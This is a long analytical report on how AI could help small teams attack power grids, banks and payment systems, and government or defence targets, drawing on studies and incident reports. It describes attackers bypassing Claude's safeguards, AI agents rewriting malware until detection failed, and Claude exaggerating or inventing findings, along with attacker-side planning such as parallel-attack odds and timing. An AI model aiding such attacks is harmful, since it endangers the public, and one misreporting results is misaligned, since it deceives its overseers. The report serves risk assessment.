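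Many solar installations now depend on the same manufacturer for their inverters, which convert the panels' output into a form the grid can use. Manufacturers can often update these inverters over the internet. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study by the consultancy DNV for the trade group SolarPower Europe, found that more than a dozen manufacturers each control well over 3,000 MW of capacity. Someone who took over one manufacturer's system on a sunny day could, in principle, disconnect more generation than grid operators in continental Europe plan to lose at once. Load shedding would then have to make up the difference. This is probably the route to a large blackout that best suits a small team, because it needs one successful break-in instead of dozens.

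Nobody appears to have published a test in which an AI agent attacks a realistic simulated grid with working protections and staff. Frenos tested only plans for attacks on industrial systems. A test on a simulated grid would be more informative than another estimate of the damage.

### What AI could supply

AI could do much of the research that took the attackers in Ukraine months, such as working out which substations matter most. It could also help attackers break into grid companies' office networks. Neither would have changed the outcome at the Polish wind farms, where the attackers already had access and knew enough to do damage. The farms were too small a part of the grid for an attack on them to cause a large blackout.

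To exceed that margin, an attacker has to disconnect many sites at nearly the same time. If the losses are spread over a day, operators can replace the power lost from each site before the next one goes offline. Suppose someone attacks 40 power plants of 100 MW each and has to disconnect more than 3,000 MW at once. At least 31 of the 40 attacks must then succeed.

| Chance that each attack works | Chance that at least 31 of 40 work |
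|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 90% | 99% |

AI that made each attack somewhat more reliable could therefore make the whole operation far more likely to succeed. Five people could hardly carry out 40 attacks by hand in one minute, but 40 agents could run in parallel. The example is optimistic for the attacker, because it assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently and that nobody raises the alarm while the agents prepare. Getting past 3,000 MW would also use up the reserves but might not cause a blackout, because load shedding comes next.

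Differences in equipment make it harder for attackers to succeed reliably. The attackers in Poland could repeat their actions at each farm because many of the farms used the same models of equipment and had similar weaknesses. Large power stations vary much more. AI makes it easier to adapt an attack to each station, but a mistake is serious when the attackers have no copy to practise on. The attackers in Kyiv made a mistake even though they had built their malware for a single target.

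People restore power largely by hand, and AI can't stop an engineer from closing a switch at a substation. But it could make remote recovery harder. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers stayed in the network for more than two and a half hours after the staff began repairs, and an AI agent in the same position could keep undoing their work. The staff would then have to disconnect the network and operate the plant locally, which takes more people. A grid company that has closed its local depots might need days to do what Ukrainian crews did in six hours.

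Operators can use AI too. US energy officials say it helps them find weak points in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). Defenders have the advantage of working from the grid's real diagrams.

### Equipment that takes months to replace

William Banks, a law professor, told Skinner that customers could be without power for "days or weeks" after a successful breach of part of the grid. Attacks so far have caused outages lasting hours. Whether a future outage lasts for weeks depends mostly on whether the attack destroys large equipment, because utilities can reload software from backups but have to order new transformers from a factory. The average wait for a large transformer in 2025 was about two and a half years, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

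Hackers can damage machinery in principle. In a 2007 test, the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending it harmful commands. That generator produced only about 2 MW. The generators in the Lloyd's scenario belong to large power stations, which have many more protections, including some that don't depend on software. No cyberattack is publicly known to have destroyed a large transformer, and the 2016 attempt to damage equipment near Kyiv failed even though the attackers had a state's resources. AI could help an attacker understand the protections, but misjudging one of them would usually cause the generator to shut down before it caught fire.

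Losing a single transformer can still be serious for whoever depends on it. In March 2025, a transformer caught fire at a substation near Heathrow, probably because moisture had got into its insulation. The airport closed for a day even though it had three supply routes, and more than 300,000 passengers were affected. Heathrow reopened quickly because it could get power by another route. Replacing the transformer would have taken much longer.

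If an attack destroyed dozens of transformers, there would be fewer ways to route power around the damage, and utilities would compete for the same few replacements. Keeping spares helps, but many large transformers are built for a particular site, so one utility's spare may not fit another's substation. These differences between sites make it hard to attack many of them at once, but they also slow repairs.

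## Banks and payments: how an attack could spread

A bank can restore its records from a copy in hours or days, while a utility may wait years for a new transformer. But even a few hours matter, because banks pay each other trillions of dollars a day, and many count on money that arrives in the morning to make payments in the afternoon. A failure at one bank can therefore leave others short of cash the same day.

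An attack on one bank could hurt others in three ways. If the bank can't send payments, other banks don't get cash they expected. If it can't trust its own records, nobody can tell what it is worth, and lenders stay away. If depositors become frightened, they may withdraw their money from that bank and others like it. Economists call this spread contagion. It can bring down a bank that owns more than it owes, because the bank can still run out of cash for the payments due today.

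### A bank that receives but cannot send

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) estimated how far the damage would spread if an attack stopped a large American bank from making payments. The three economists worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank (the Fed), and used records of payments on Fedwire, the network that carries most large payments between American banks.

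Each bank on Fedwire keeps money, called reserves, in an account at the Fed. When one bank pays another, the Fed immediately moves reserves from the first bank's account to the second's, and the payment is final. In 2018, banks sent about $2.8 trillion a day this way. The five most active banks sent almost half of it, while the median bank sent less than $1 million.

A Fedwire payment needs an instruction only from the sender. A bank whose computers are down therefore keeps receiving money that it can't send out, which is why Eisenbach and colleagues call it a "liquidity black hole".

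In a hypothetical example, Bank B starts the day with $100 billion in reserves. It expects $40 billion from Bank A and owes Bank A $38 billion, so it should end the day with $102 billion. If an attack stops Bank A from sending payments but Bank B still pays what it owes, Bank B ends the day with $62 billion. Bank A still owes it the $40 billion, but Bank B can't use that debt to make payments.

The model counts a bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day are below

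average of the past 30 days − 2 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the bank's balance normally varies. If Bank B's reserves have averaged $100 billion with a standard deviation of $10 billion, the threshold is $80 billion, so the bank counts as impaired at $62 billion. An impaired bank is unusually short of cash, but it may still be open and making all its payments. The researchers used this definition because they couldn't observe how much cash each bank wanted to hold.

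For each day of 2018, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee deleted every payment that one of the five most active banks had sent, kept all other payments unchanged, and recalculated the balances. On average, 6% of banks became impaired. Most were large, because large banks pay each other so much. The impaired banks held an average of about 38% of all bank assets, excluding those of the attacked bank. The journal version of the study, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), puts that average at 31%.

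The result, often quoted as "38% of the network", doesn't mean that 38% of banks would be affected or that 38% of payments would stop.

### How other banks would respond

The basic version of the model assumes that other banks don't react and keep making payments as usual, even to the bank that can't pay them back. If they noticed the problem and stopped paying that bank, fewer would run short of money.

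Banks might also stop paying everyone. In a second version, a bank keeps its remaining cash for the rest of the day once the gap between its payments out and payments in reaches the largest it had at any moment in 2018. This hoarding raises the number of impaired banks only slightly, because it protects the hoarder's balance while draining everyone else's. The larger effect is on payments that never happen, which are worth about three quarters of a day's US economic output on average, excluding the attacked bank's own payments.

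That comparison makes the effect sound bigger than it is, since banks move the same money many times a day. Most of the missing payments were between banks rather than for customers. Banks could probably handle some of these payments through backup systems, because the payments are few and large, and they partly cancel each other out.

Eisenbach and colleagues also changed which institutions the attack disables, and for how long.

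| What the attack disables | Average result |
|---|---|
| One of the five most active banks for a day | Impaired banks hold 38% of assets (31% in the 2022 version) |
| The same bank for five days | Almost 60% |
| A supplier that several large and medium-sized banks share | 60% |
| The right group of American banks with under $10 billion in assets each | Can impair one of the top five on 9% of days |
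| The same, with US branches of foreign banks included | Can impair one of the top five on 72% of days |

The last two rows matter most for small teams, because smaller banks usually have weaker defences. But on the days when a group of small American banks was enough, the attacker needed 24 of them on average, and had to pick the right ones on the right day. The researchers found these groups by searching payment records. Money and Banking's *Cyber risk, financial stability and the payments system* points out that such information is normally not public.

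Timing is easier to learn, because payments peak on predictable dates. An attack on one of them would affect about 11% more of the network than an attack on an average day. Someone who studied the target bank's payments could raise that to about 25%, and someone with perfect knowledge of the whole network could raise it to 63%. An agent that spent weeks inside a bank could plausibly work out its busiest days, but it would not see the rest of the network from there.

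The model also does not cover AI or give a probability that an attack would succeed. It starts with a bank unable to send any payments for a full day. A small team would have to cause that outage at one of the best-defended companies in the country and stop the bank's staff from sending its most urgent payments some other way.

### When the attack hits the payment system itself

An attacker could also target the payment systems that connect banks. Some of these systems reduce the cash banks need by offsetting what they owe each other. If Bank A owes Bank B $100 million and Bank B owes Bank A $95 million, Bank A pays only the $5 million difference.

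Two such systems, CHIPS for dollar payments and CLS for currency trades, each handled about $1.7 trillion a day in 2018. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if banks sent all these payments over Fedwire in full, the extra payments would average three times a bank's reserves if CHIPS closed and twice if CLS closed. Banks would presumably delay many of those payments, leaving the recipients short of money.

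Payment systems have failed by accident without causing a crisis. On 27 February 2025 a hardware fault stopped the euro area's main payment system for much of the working day. Some people got wages or pensions late, but no bank collapsed. The outage stopped all the banks at once, so none of them accumulated the others' cash, and nobody had to wonder whether an intruder was still in the system.

### What a central bank can and cannot replace

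When a bank can't send payments, the reserves stay in its account at the central bank. The central bank can lend the same amount to the banks that are short and be repaid when the payments resume. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the Fed would have needed to lend an average of $122 billion on the first day, and $1 trillion by the fifth, to bring every impaired bank back to its threshold.

A trillion dollars was more than 20% of the Fed's balance sheet in 2018, but the Fed added more than that to it in under a month in March 2020. The five-day figure also assumes that other banks keep sending money to the attacked bank all week, when they would surely stop. A shortage of cash alone is therefore unlikely to turn an attack into a disaster, as long as the central bank acts quickly and its own systems work.

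The Federal Reserve has lent to banks during payment disruptions before. In November 1985, a software fault at the Bank of New York prevented it from delivering government bonds, while it still had to pay for the bonds it received. The Fed lent it more than $20 billion overnight. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged banks' communications in Manhattan, payments between banks broke down, and the next day the Fed lent about $45 billion.

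But if Ostley Water has its account at the attacked bank, lending to other banks won't pay Ostley's staff or its chemical supplier. Authorities could give the attacked bank time to recover by declaring a bank holiday, and they could suspend the rules on how much cash other banks must hold. They could also name the banks that the attack hasn't touched, so that customers and lenders don't avoid every bank. Each of these measures would work much better if the authorities knew what had happened, which they might not for days.

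### When nobody trusts the records

An attack that changes a bank's data could take much longer to repair than one that locks the data. If a bank with a million accounts discovered that someone had altered 1,000 balances, but didn't know which ones, it couldn't vouch for any balance. Its latest backups might contain the same errors, so it would have to find the last good copy and work forward through every transaction since then.

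That copy could be old. Eisenbach and colleagues cite figures from 2020 in which financial firms took more than six months on average to notice a breach. An intruder who altered data throughout that time could corrupt a long series of backups, though not every intruder does this.

A bank in this position would probably choose to stop paying, because Fedwire payments are final and it couldn't recall money sent to the wrong place. Other banks would then run short of money, just as they would if the attack had disabled the bank's computers. They also wouldn't know whether the missing money would ever arrive. If banks had to treat the missing payments as losses, an impaired bank at the 95th percentile of losses would lose 37% of its core capital in a day. Lenders who couldn't tell which banks had losses that large would have good reason to stop lending to all banks.

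Altering the records convincingly is hard, however. The sending and receiving banks both record a payment, and often the central bank does too, so a false entry tends to show up when they compare records. To avoid that, an intruder would need to understand how the bank checks its books. AI could help by reading the bank's internal manuals, but it couldn't change the copies that other banks hold.

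Banks have prepared more for attacks that damage data than for most other kinds. Each night, many American banks store a copy of their customers' accounts in a vault cut off from their own networks. In 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 109 banks how they would recover from an attack that had ruined their main databases. It found that they had plans but needed to improve them. A written plan also doesn't show how long recovery would take with an intruder still in the network, which was the difficulty at the Polish heating plant.

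### Suppliers that banks share

A small team could do more damage by attacking a bank's supplier than by attacking the bank itself. Hundreds of banks may rent the same software for running accounts or sending payments, and many of them are too small to check how secure it is. Each may also assume that the others are checking.

The 60% result for a shared supplier shows how much could depend on one company. But that figure appears to include the supplier's customers, while the 38% for a single bank leaves out the bank that was attacked, so the two are less comparable than they look. The researchers also assumed that every customer loses the ability to pay as soon as the supplier does.

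Real attacks on suppliers have had smaller effects. In March 2020 Finastra, which provides payment services to banks, disconnected its servers after what appears to have been a ransomware attack, and some of its customers lost access to payments. In July 2024 ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, which runs banking systems for small lenders across India. The country's payments operator cut the company off to protect everyone else, and nearly 300 banks couldn't use the payment system for about a day. Together, those banks handled only about 0.5% of the country's payments.

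The Indian case is the most useful comparison for an attack by a small team. One break-in stopped hundreds of banks, and the attackers didn't need AI. But the banks were small, so the operator could isolate their supplier without cutting off any major bank. Isolating a cloud company that the largest banks use would do much more damage, so the operator might hesitate, giving the attack more time to spread.

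A shared supplier can also make banks safer, because a specialist company can afford security staff that a village bank can't.

### Rumours made with AI

The easiest way to attack a bank may be to frighten its customers. This doesn't require breaking into its systems, and AI is good at producing convincing text and pictures in large amounts.

In February 2025 the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a British study of this risk. They showed bank customers samples of AI-made content, including fake news that deposits weren't safe and memes that seemed to joke about a bank's security. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6% of the 500 people polled said they were extremely likely to move their money after seeing such material, and another 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to.

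From these answers, the researchers projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. With an average balance of £8,267, that comes to £3.3 million, or £10.7 million if people shared the adverts. In another estimate, £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million. Howcroft explains in *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* that this figure combines average deposits, the price of social media adverts and guesses about how many people would see them.

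The study measured only what people said they would do with their money. Poll respondents were asked to look at the material, while people scrolling through a feed mostly ignore adverts. Some people who intend to move their money would check with the bank first or never get round to it. The projection also assumes that everyone who acts withdraws the whole average balance. The total is extremely sensitive to these assumptions.

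| People who empty their accounts, per 1,000 adverts | Deposits moved |
|---|---|
| 405 (the study's projection) | £3.3 million |
| 40 | £331,000 |
| 4 | £33,000 |

Even the bottom row might be generous for an ordinary advert.

The reported results also include no comparison with rumours written by people, so they don't measure how much AI adds. The closest thing to such a measure is a test in which AI produced 1,000 tweets in under a minute. That is far more than a person could write in that time, but getting people to see and believe the tweets is probably harder than writing them.

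### How fast a real run can be

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, about a quarter of their deposits and an average of $29 million a minute. At that rate, withdrawing the £3.3 million in the British study would take about nine seconds.

In theory, a small team could move as much money as left Silicon Valley Bank in one day. At £10 of advertising for every £1 million moved, this would cost about £340,000. But with average British balances, around four million people would have to empty their accounts, and few banks have that many customers who would all see the same adverts and believe them.

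Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were also unusual. Most were companies with far more in the bank than the US government insures, and many knew each other. The bank had just announced a real loss of $1.8 billion. The British study cites First Republic, another American bank that failed in 2023, as a collapse that bots and online campaigns accelerated. But First Republic also had large paper losses and many uninsured deposits. Neither case shows that a false story can bring down a healthy bank.

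False rumours can make customers queue at a bank. In May 2019 a WhatsApp rumour that Metro Bank was about to fail sent customers to its London branches to empty their safe deposit boxes. The bank had admitted an accounting error a few months earlier, which made the rumour easier to believe. People wrote the rumour without AI, and the bank survived.

Deposit insurance is the main protection against runs. In Britain it covers up to £120,000 per person at each bank if the bank fails, but it doesn't cover a temporary loss of access. It is less likely to stop withdrawals by companies with large balances, or by people who don't know about it or need their money that week.

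A rumour that a bank's money has gone would be more believable during a real attack, because it would fit what customers can see, such as an app that has stopped working. But Eisenbach and colleagues note that such an attack may also prevent a run, because customers can't withdraw from a bank whose systems are down. They might instead withdraw from its other services or from other banks.

Banks could respond by writing to their customers. *Bank Run, Interrupted* tested this by using a language model to simulate a representative population of depositors who see a viral panic post, then varying what the bank told them. The simulated withdrawals spread from one depositor to another through a network. The study checked the model's answers against human ones, which makes it a reasonable way to compare messages before a crisis, but it doesn't show how many real customers would withdraw their money.

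The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) lists the British research as a hazard because it describes no run that AI caused. Revolut's head of financial crime, Woody Malouf, told Howcroft that such a run was unlikely but possible. That seems about right for a healthy, insured bank. A team would probably have a better chance against a bank already in difficulty. It could also profit by betting that the bank's shares would fall, a motive that is missing from an attack on a water supply, though the bet would leave a record with a stockbroker.

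### The warnings of 2026

Financial authorities became much more worried in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its ability to find software flaws. In May the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said that the best models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, at lower cost, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026).

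The fullest official case came from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. The ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) reports that its board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The formal warning followed on 7 July.

The ESRB's central concern in its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) is the same rush of patches that the NCSC predicted. The ESRB argues that if AI reveals too many serious flaws at once, banks may have to choose between staying exposed and cutting back on testing. It expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short to medium term, since banks also depend on slow suppliers and old systems.

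These arguments are sensible, but they aren't measurements. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) relies heavily on AISI's results from The Last Ones as evidence. Those results support the claim that AI got much better at attacking office networks, but an undefended practice network doesn't represent a bank well. The ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited. It also describes three scenarios, from a local incident to disruption of the whole system, but doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

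The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, also from July, gave AI cyber risk more prominence than before. According to UK Finance (2026), a trade body, the report's message was that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of a familiar risk. The Bank also confirmed that it would consult on new rules for managing that risk.

In August the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which advises the G20 countries, wrote to their finance ministers. In its press release, the FSB (2026) calls AI's potential effect on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" that the newest models raise. Its summary of the letter is more cautious, stating only that AI "may" have the ability to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. The letter also points to the financial system's dependence on a small number of suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds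 the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

The four warnings use similar wording because the institutions behind them overlap. Andrew Bailey runs the Bank of England and also chairs the FSB. The ECB's president chairs the ESRB, whose warning cites the ECB's own demands on banks. These institutions employ people who know payment systems extremely well, so their judgement deserves some weight, but the warnings are not independent findings.

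### What supervisors found inside banks

On the day the ESRB published its warning, the ECB wrote to the chief executives of the roughly 110 large banks it supervises directly. ECB (2026) told them to take "immediate and proactive measures" and asked each for a plan by 31 October. Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reports that the plans had to cover faster patching, better detection and closer checks on suppliers. To give banks time, the ECB postponed its yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September to February 2027. It intended to compare the plans and look for weaknesses that many banks shared.

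When the ECB examined banks for its latest annual review, it found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three quarters received poor scores, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. This is better evidence about banks than any test of an AI model on a practice network. However, a deficiency can be anything from an incomplete list of equipment to a serious security hole, and the scores are supervisors' judgements, so a bank with a poor score can still be very hard to break into.

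Concern persisted into December. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports a call for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The second demand is reasonable, because a bank can install a patch only after its supplier has written it, and bank supervisors have far less power over software companies than over banks.

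### Rehearsing an attack

European rules require the most important financial firms to let skilled testers attack their live systems at least once every three years. The testers study who might target the bank and imitate those attackers' methods, while most of the bank's staff don't know that a test is under way. Unlike AISI's ranges, these tests include defenders who might notice the intruder and respond.

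AI is improving so quickly that three years is a long time between tests. A bank that passed in early 2025 faced testers with far weaker tools than the agents anyone can now rent. The tests would clearly be better if testers used the newest models and returned more often. The results would also be some of the best evidence of how AI performs against a defended bank, though supervisors would have good reasons to keep the details private.

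Exercises at one bank can't show what would happen if many were hit at once. The EU has a framework for its authorities to share information and coordinate in a major cyber incident, but the European Systemic Risk Board thinks there is currently no fully effective way to limit the damage if attacks succeed at many institutions at the same time.

### What attackers have done to banks so far

No AI-assisted attack is publicly known to have stopped a major bank or payment system. Outages like those at banks in November 2026 don't by themselves prove that there was an attack, let alone one that depended on AI. The ESRB's warning says that criminals already use AI to improve their attacks, but it gives no example of a bank that had to stop making payments as a result.

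The nearest precedent, in November 2023, predates capable AI agents. Ransomware hit the New York brokerage arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. The brokerage could no longer settle its US government bond trades normally, and for a time it owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that settled them. The brokerage's parent put in money to cover the debt, and the bond market kept working. This was a small version of what Eisenbach and colleagues had modelled, except that the money came from the parent rather than the central bank.

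Most attackers who gain deep access to a bank's systems have preferred stealing money to disrupting the bank. In 2016 thieves used false payment messages to take more than $100 million from the account that Bangladesh's central bank held in New York. Thieves need the payment system to keep running until the money arrives. Attackers with a political motive or a ransom to demand are the most likely to want to stop it, but a ransom is easier to collect from one bank that can still pay than from a country whose banks can't make payments.

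## National security: government secrets, defence and misread attacks

Most intruders in government networks want to steal information. A small team could weaken a country's security by stealing it, by disrupting services and suppliers that the armed forces need, or by carrying out an attack that a government blames on another state.

Governments usually keep their most secret files on networks with no connection to the internet, so a small team is more likely to reach a weapons supplier's designs or a tax office's records. Tax records matter to defence because spies can combine them with other data. For example, an employer's name, a home address and a car's number plate may together show where an intelligence officer lives.

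Armed forces also depend on ordinary companies. If Ostley Water supplied an air base, an intruder who couldn't break into the base's own network might still be able to cut off its water.

### Three campaigns that relied on AI

Investigators have described three campaigns in which AI did much of the technical work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers a criminal who stole data and demanded ransoms. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers spying that the company blames on a Chinese state group. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* states that Gambit Security investigated the third campaign, against Mexican government bodies, and published its full report in April 2026.

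| | Extortion, 2025 | Mexico, 2025–26 | Espionage, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | One person | One person or a small group | A state group of unknown size |
| Targets | Potentially 17 or more organisations | Nine or ten organisations | About 30 companies and agencies |
| AI's share | Helped at every stage, from scanning to ransom notes | Ran thousands of commands | 80–90% of the tactical work |
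| Successes | Data stolen from several victims | 150 gigabytes of data, though some victims deny a breach | A handful of break-ins |
| Reported AI errors | None | Failed password guesses at the Monterrey water utility | Exaggerated and invented findings |
| How investigators found it | Not disclosed | The attacker had left files exposed online | The attack went on long enough to trigger detection |

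The extortion and the Mexican breach are evidence about small teams. The espionage campaign is evidence that states gain from AI too.

### One criminal with a defence contractor's files

The extortionist used Claude Code to break into organisations including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points, helped the attacker move through networks and sorted the stolen files. It also analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand, typically between $75,000 and $500,000.

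One victim was a defence contractor, and the stolen files included documents covered by US export controls on military technology. Anthropic published a reconstruction of a ransom note that threatened to send a company's secrets, including weapons specifications, to competitors and foreign manufacturers. The attacker wanted money, but carrying out the threat would also have damaged national security.

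Anthropic concludes that one person can now have the impact of a criminal team. However, it doesn't compare this attacker with a similar one working without AI, and the attacker was probably not a beginner, since they gave Claude a file of preferred methods. In an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said AI had helped "a sophisticated actor" who would otherwise have needed a team. The case is therefore better evidence that AI lets skilled criminals attack more victims than that it makes unskilled people skilled.

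### What the attacker took from Mexico

Accounts of the Mexican breach differ on how many attackers were involved and how many organisations were breached. Gambit's April report describes a single attacker, according to VPN Central, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the breach to a small group. Both give nine agencies, but an earlier count in ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) was at least ten, including a financial institution.

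The record counts are more confusing. SOCRadar lists 195 million taxpayer records from the federal tax authority and about 220 million civil records from Mexico City's registry. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so many of these records must be duplicates, or belong to companies or people who have died. If all 415 million fitted into the 150 gigabytes that Gambit first reported, each would average about 360 bytes, or a few lines of text, which is plausible for database entries but not for scanned documents.

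Some of the alleged victims deny being breached. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the national electoral institute had found no unauthorised access and that the state of Jalisco denied a breach. The tax authority also dismissed the report, according to SC Media. Yet SOCRadar's list includes 50,000 patient records and the records of 17,000 domestic violence victims from Jalisco. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. A government may want to avoid embarrassment, and Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its first findings.

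Anthropic and OpenAI both banned accounts that the attacker had used. The bans confirm that the attacker used AI, but not how much data was stolen. Claude at first warned that the requests looked malicious, and it still refused occasionally after the attacker had bypassed its safeguards. Gambit said ChatGPT also gave advice on moving through the networks, but OpenAI said its tools had refused to help.

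The security company CovertSwarm criticised Gambit's description of what Claude had done as imprecise. For example, the description could mean either that Claude found a working password or that it only guessed at one. CovertSwarm also asked whether anyone had tested the attack plans that Claude wrote, since even a thousand detailed plans help an attacker only if they work.

Gambit's researchers found the breach by chance while testing new ways to look for hackers, because the attacker's conversations with Claude were publicly accessible. A more careful attacker might have escaped notice, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented among the known cases. According to Gambit, the attacker wanted as many government employees' identities as possible, but nobody has shown what happened to those identities afterwards. Unit 42 has since described what appears to be related activity, which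 continued until at least June 2026.

### How a state group used the same model

The group that Anthropic links to China chose its targets and then had Claude do most of the work. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could in theory supervise 24 such attacks at once.

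In practice, checking Claude's work would have taken longer. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or secrets that were already public. An agent can test a password by trying it, but deciding whether a stolen document matters takes more judgement.

The group also had to build the software that divided an attack into tasks and passed them to Claude. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said this was the hardest part and needed the most human work. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed about ten people.

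Anthropic's report gave outsiders little to check because it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that other organisations therefore couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the techniques were all standard and existing tools could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies and research labs.

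That reply only partly answers the criticism, because private sharing doesn't let independent researchers test Anthropic's conclusions. Even full indicators would show only that the attacks happened. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, objected that outsiders don't know which tasks AI sped up and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. Her objection matters more for measuring uplift.

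If Anthropic is right about who was responsible, the campaign shows that AI helps strong attackers as well as weak ones. Uren (2025) argues that automated spying particularly suits China because the speed and scale of automation help states that care more about hacking many targets than about staying hidden. A defence ministry could then face more attacks from states as well as from small teams.

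### A lone activist, two students and a Russian group

By September 2026, anyone could download attack frameworks that reproduced much of the software the Chinese group had needed to build, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The new report also includes indicators of compromise for several cases, which answers part of the earlier criticism.

The clearest small-scale case is a French-speaking activist who worked alone and targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media companies and think tanks. The activist got into at least 14 of them and stole data that included about 140,000 records revealing people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the activist then built a search engine that combined stolen data with tens of millions of records from older leaks, so that anyone could look up a supporter of the targeted movement by name.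 A hostile intelligence service would find a similar tool for looking up soldiers or officials very useful.

Another group, in China, included two undergraduates. Its agents searched security products and network equipment for flaws and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The group targeted about 50 organisations and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. In its account of the case, Anthropic calls this espionage and notes that some of the data collection matched a state's interests, but it doesn't say that a state directed the students.

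In a third case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied the parts and what the maker planned to release next. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer recognised it.

Anthropic concludes from cases like these that states now differ from other attackers more in intent than in sophistication. That seems too strong. The activist mostly attacked political organisations and their suppliers, while the Russian group went after military intelligence and compromised hotel internet providers to reach particular officials. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, which it says are not typical. The report shows that one person can now run a campaign against dozens of organisations, but it doesn't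 show that the same person could steal what a state can.

### Disrupting what the armed forces need

Cyberattacks have so far played a supporting part in wars. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Caracas, which briefly lost power as US forces entered Venezuela. A short blackout is useful to an invading army, but a small team without one would need to cause a much longer disruption to have the same military importance. Even Russia failed to do this in 2022, when its attacks on Ukrainian communications and energy had limited effects and Ukraine recovered quickly.

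Such attacks belong to what strategists call the gray zone, the range of hostile acts that stay below the level of armed conflict. Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI could lift cyberattacks out of it. They compare the speed at which an attacker causes damage, *Va*, with the speed at which the victim repairs it, *Vr*. In the simplest case, the number of systems out of action after *t* days is

(Va − Vr) × t

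If an attacker disables 15 of a fuel supplier's machines a day and the staff restore 10, 150 machines are out of action after 30 days. If the staff could restore 15 a day, no backlog would build up. With AI, an attacker could keep finding new ways in for weeks, and Bahrami and colleagues think such a campaign could rival bombing in its effect.

The calculation assumes the attacker always has more machines to reach. Staff can disconnect the network to stop new damage from outside, but they then have to work without it. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the two speeds for particular industries, and that no complete example of a strategic campaign using AI is public.

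Bahrami and colleagues' strongest cases are cyberattacks on Iran that they attribute to Israel. These disabled most of the country's petrol stations twice, started a fire at a steel mill and destroyed $90 million in cryptocurrency. But the attacks on the railways and the steel mill, and the first on the petrol stations, took place in 2021 and 2022, before capable AI agents existed. Bahrami and colleagues infer that AI now helps Israel keep its access to so many targets, because people could hardly monitor them all. That is plausible, but the attacks are better evidence of what a state can do with years of preparation than of what AI can do. Even with that preparation, Bahrami and colleagues found no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour.

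### How a government could blame the wrong state

Bahrami and colleagues write about states and don't discuss attacks that a government misreads. But if cyberattacks can do as much damage as bombs, blaming the wrong attacker becomes more dangerous. The argument has five steps.

1. A small team attacks something that a government considers vital, perhaps during a crisis.
2. The attack looks like the work of a state.
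3. Officials blame a rival before investigators have finished.
4. The government retaliates.
5. The rival, which had nothing to do with the first attack, sees the retaliation as unprovoked and hits back.

AI matters most at the second step. According to Anthropic's September report, investigators can no longer rely on an attack's sophistication to tell them who is behind it. Suppose, for example, that states carry out 10 of every 100 attacks on defence suppliers and small teams carry out the other 90. Suppose also that half of the states' attacks are sophisticated, and that AI raises the share of small teams' attacks that are sophisticated from 1% to 20%.

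| Per 100 attacks | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attacks by states | 5 | 5 |
| Sophisticated attacks by small teams | 0.9 | 18 |
| Chance that a state is behind a sophisticated attack | 85% | 22% |

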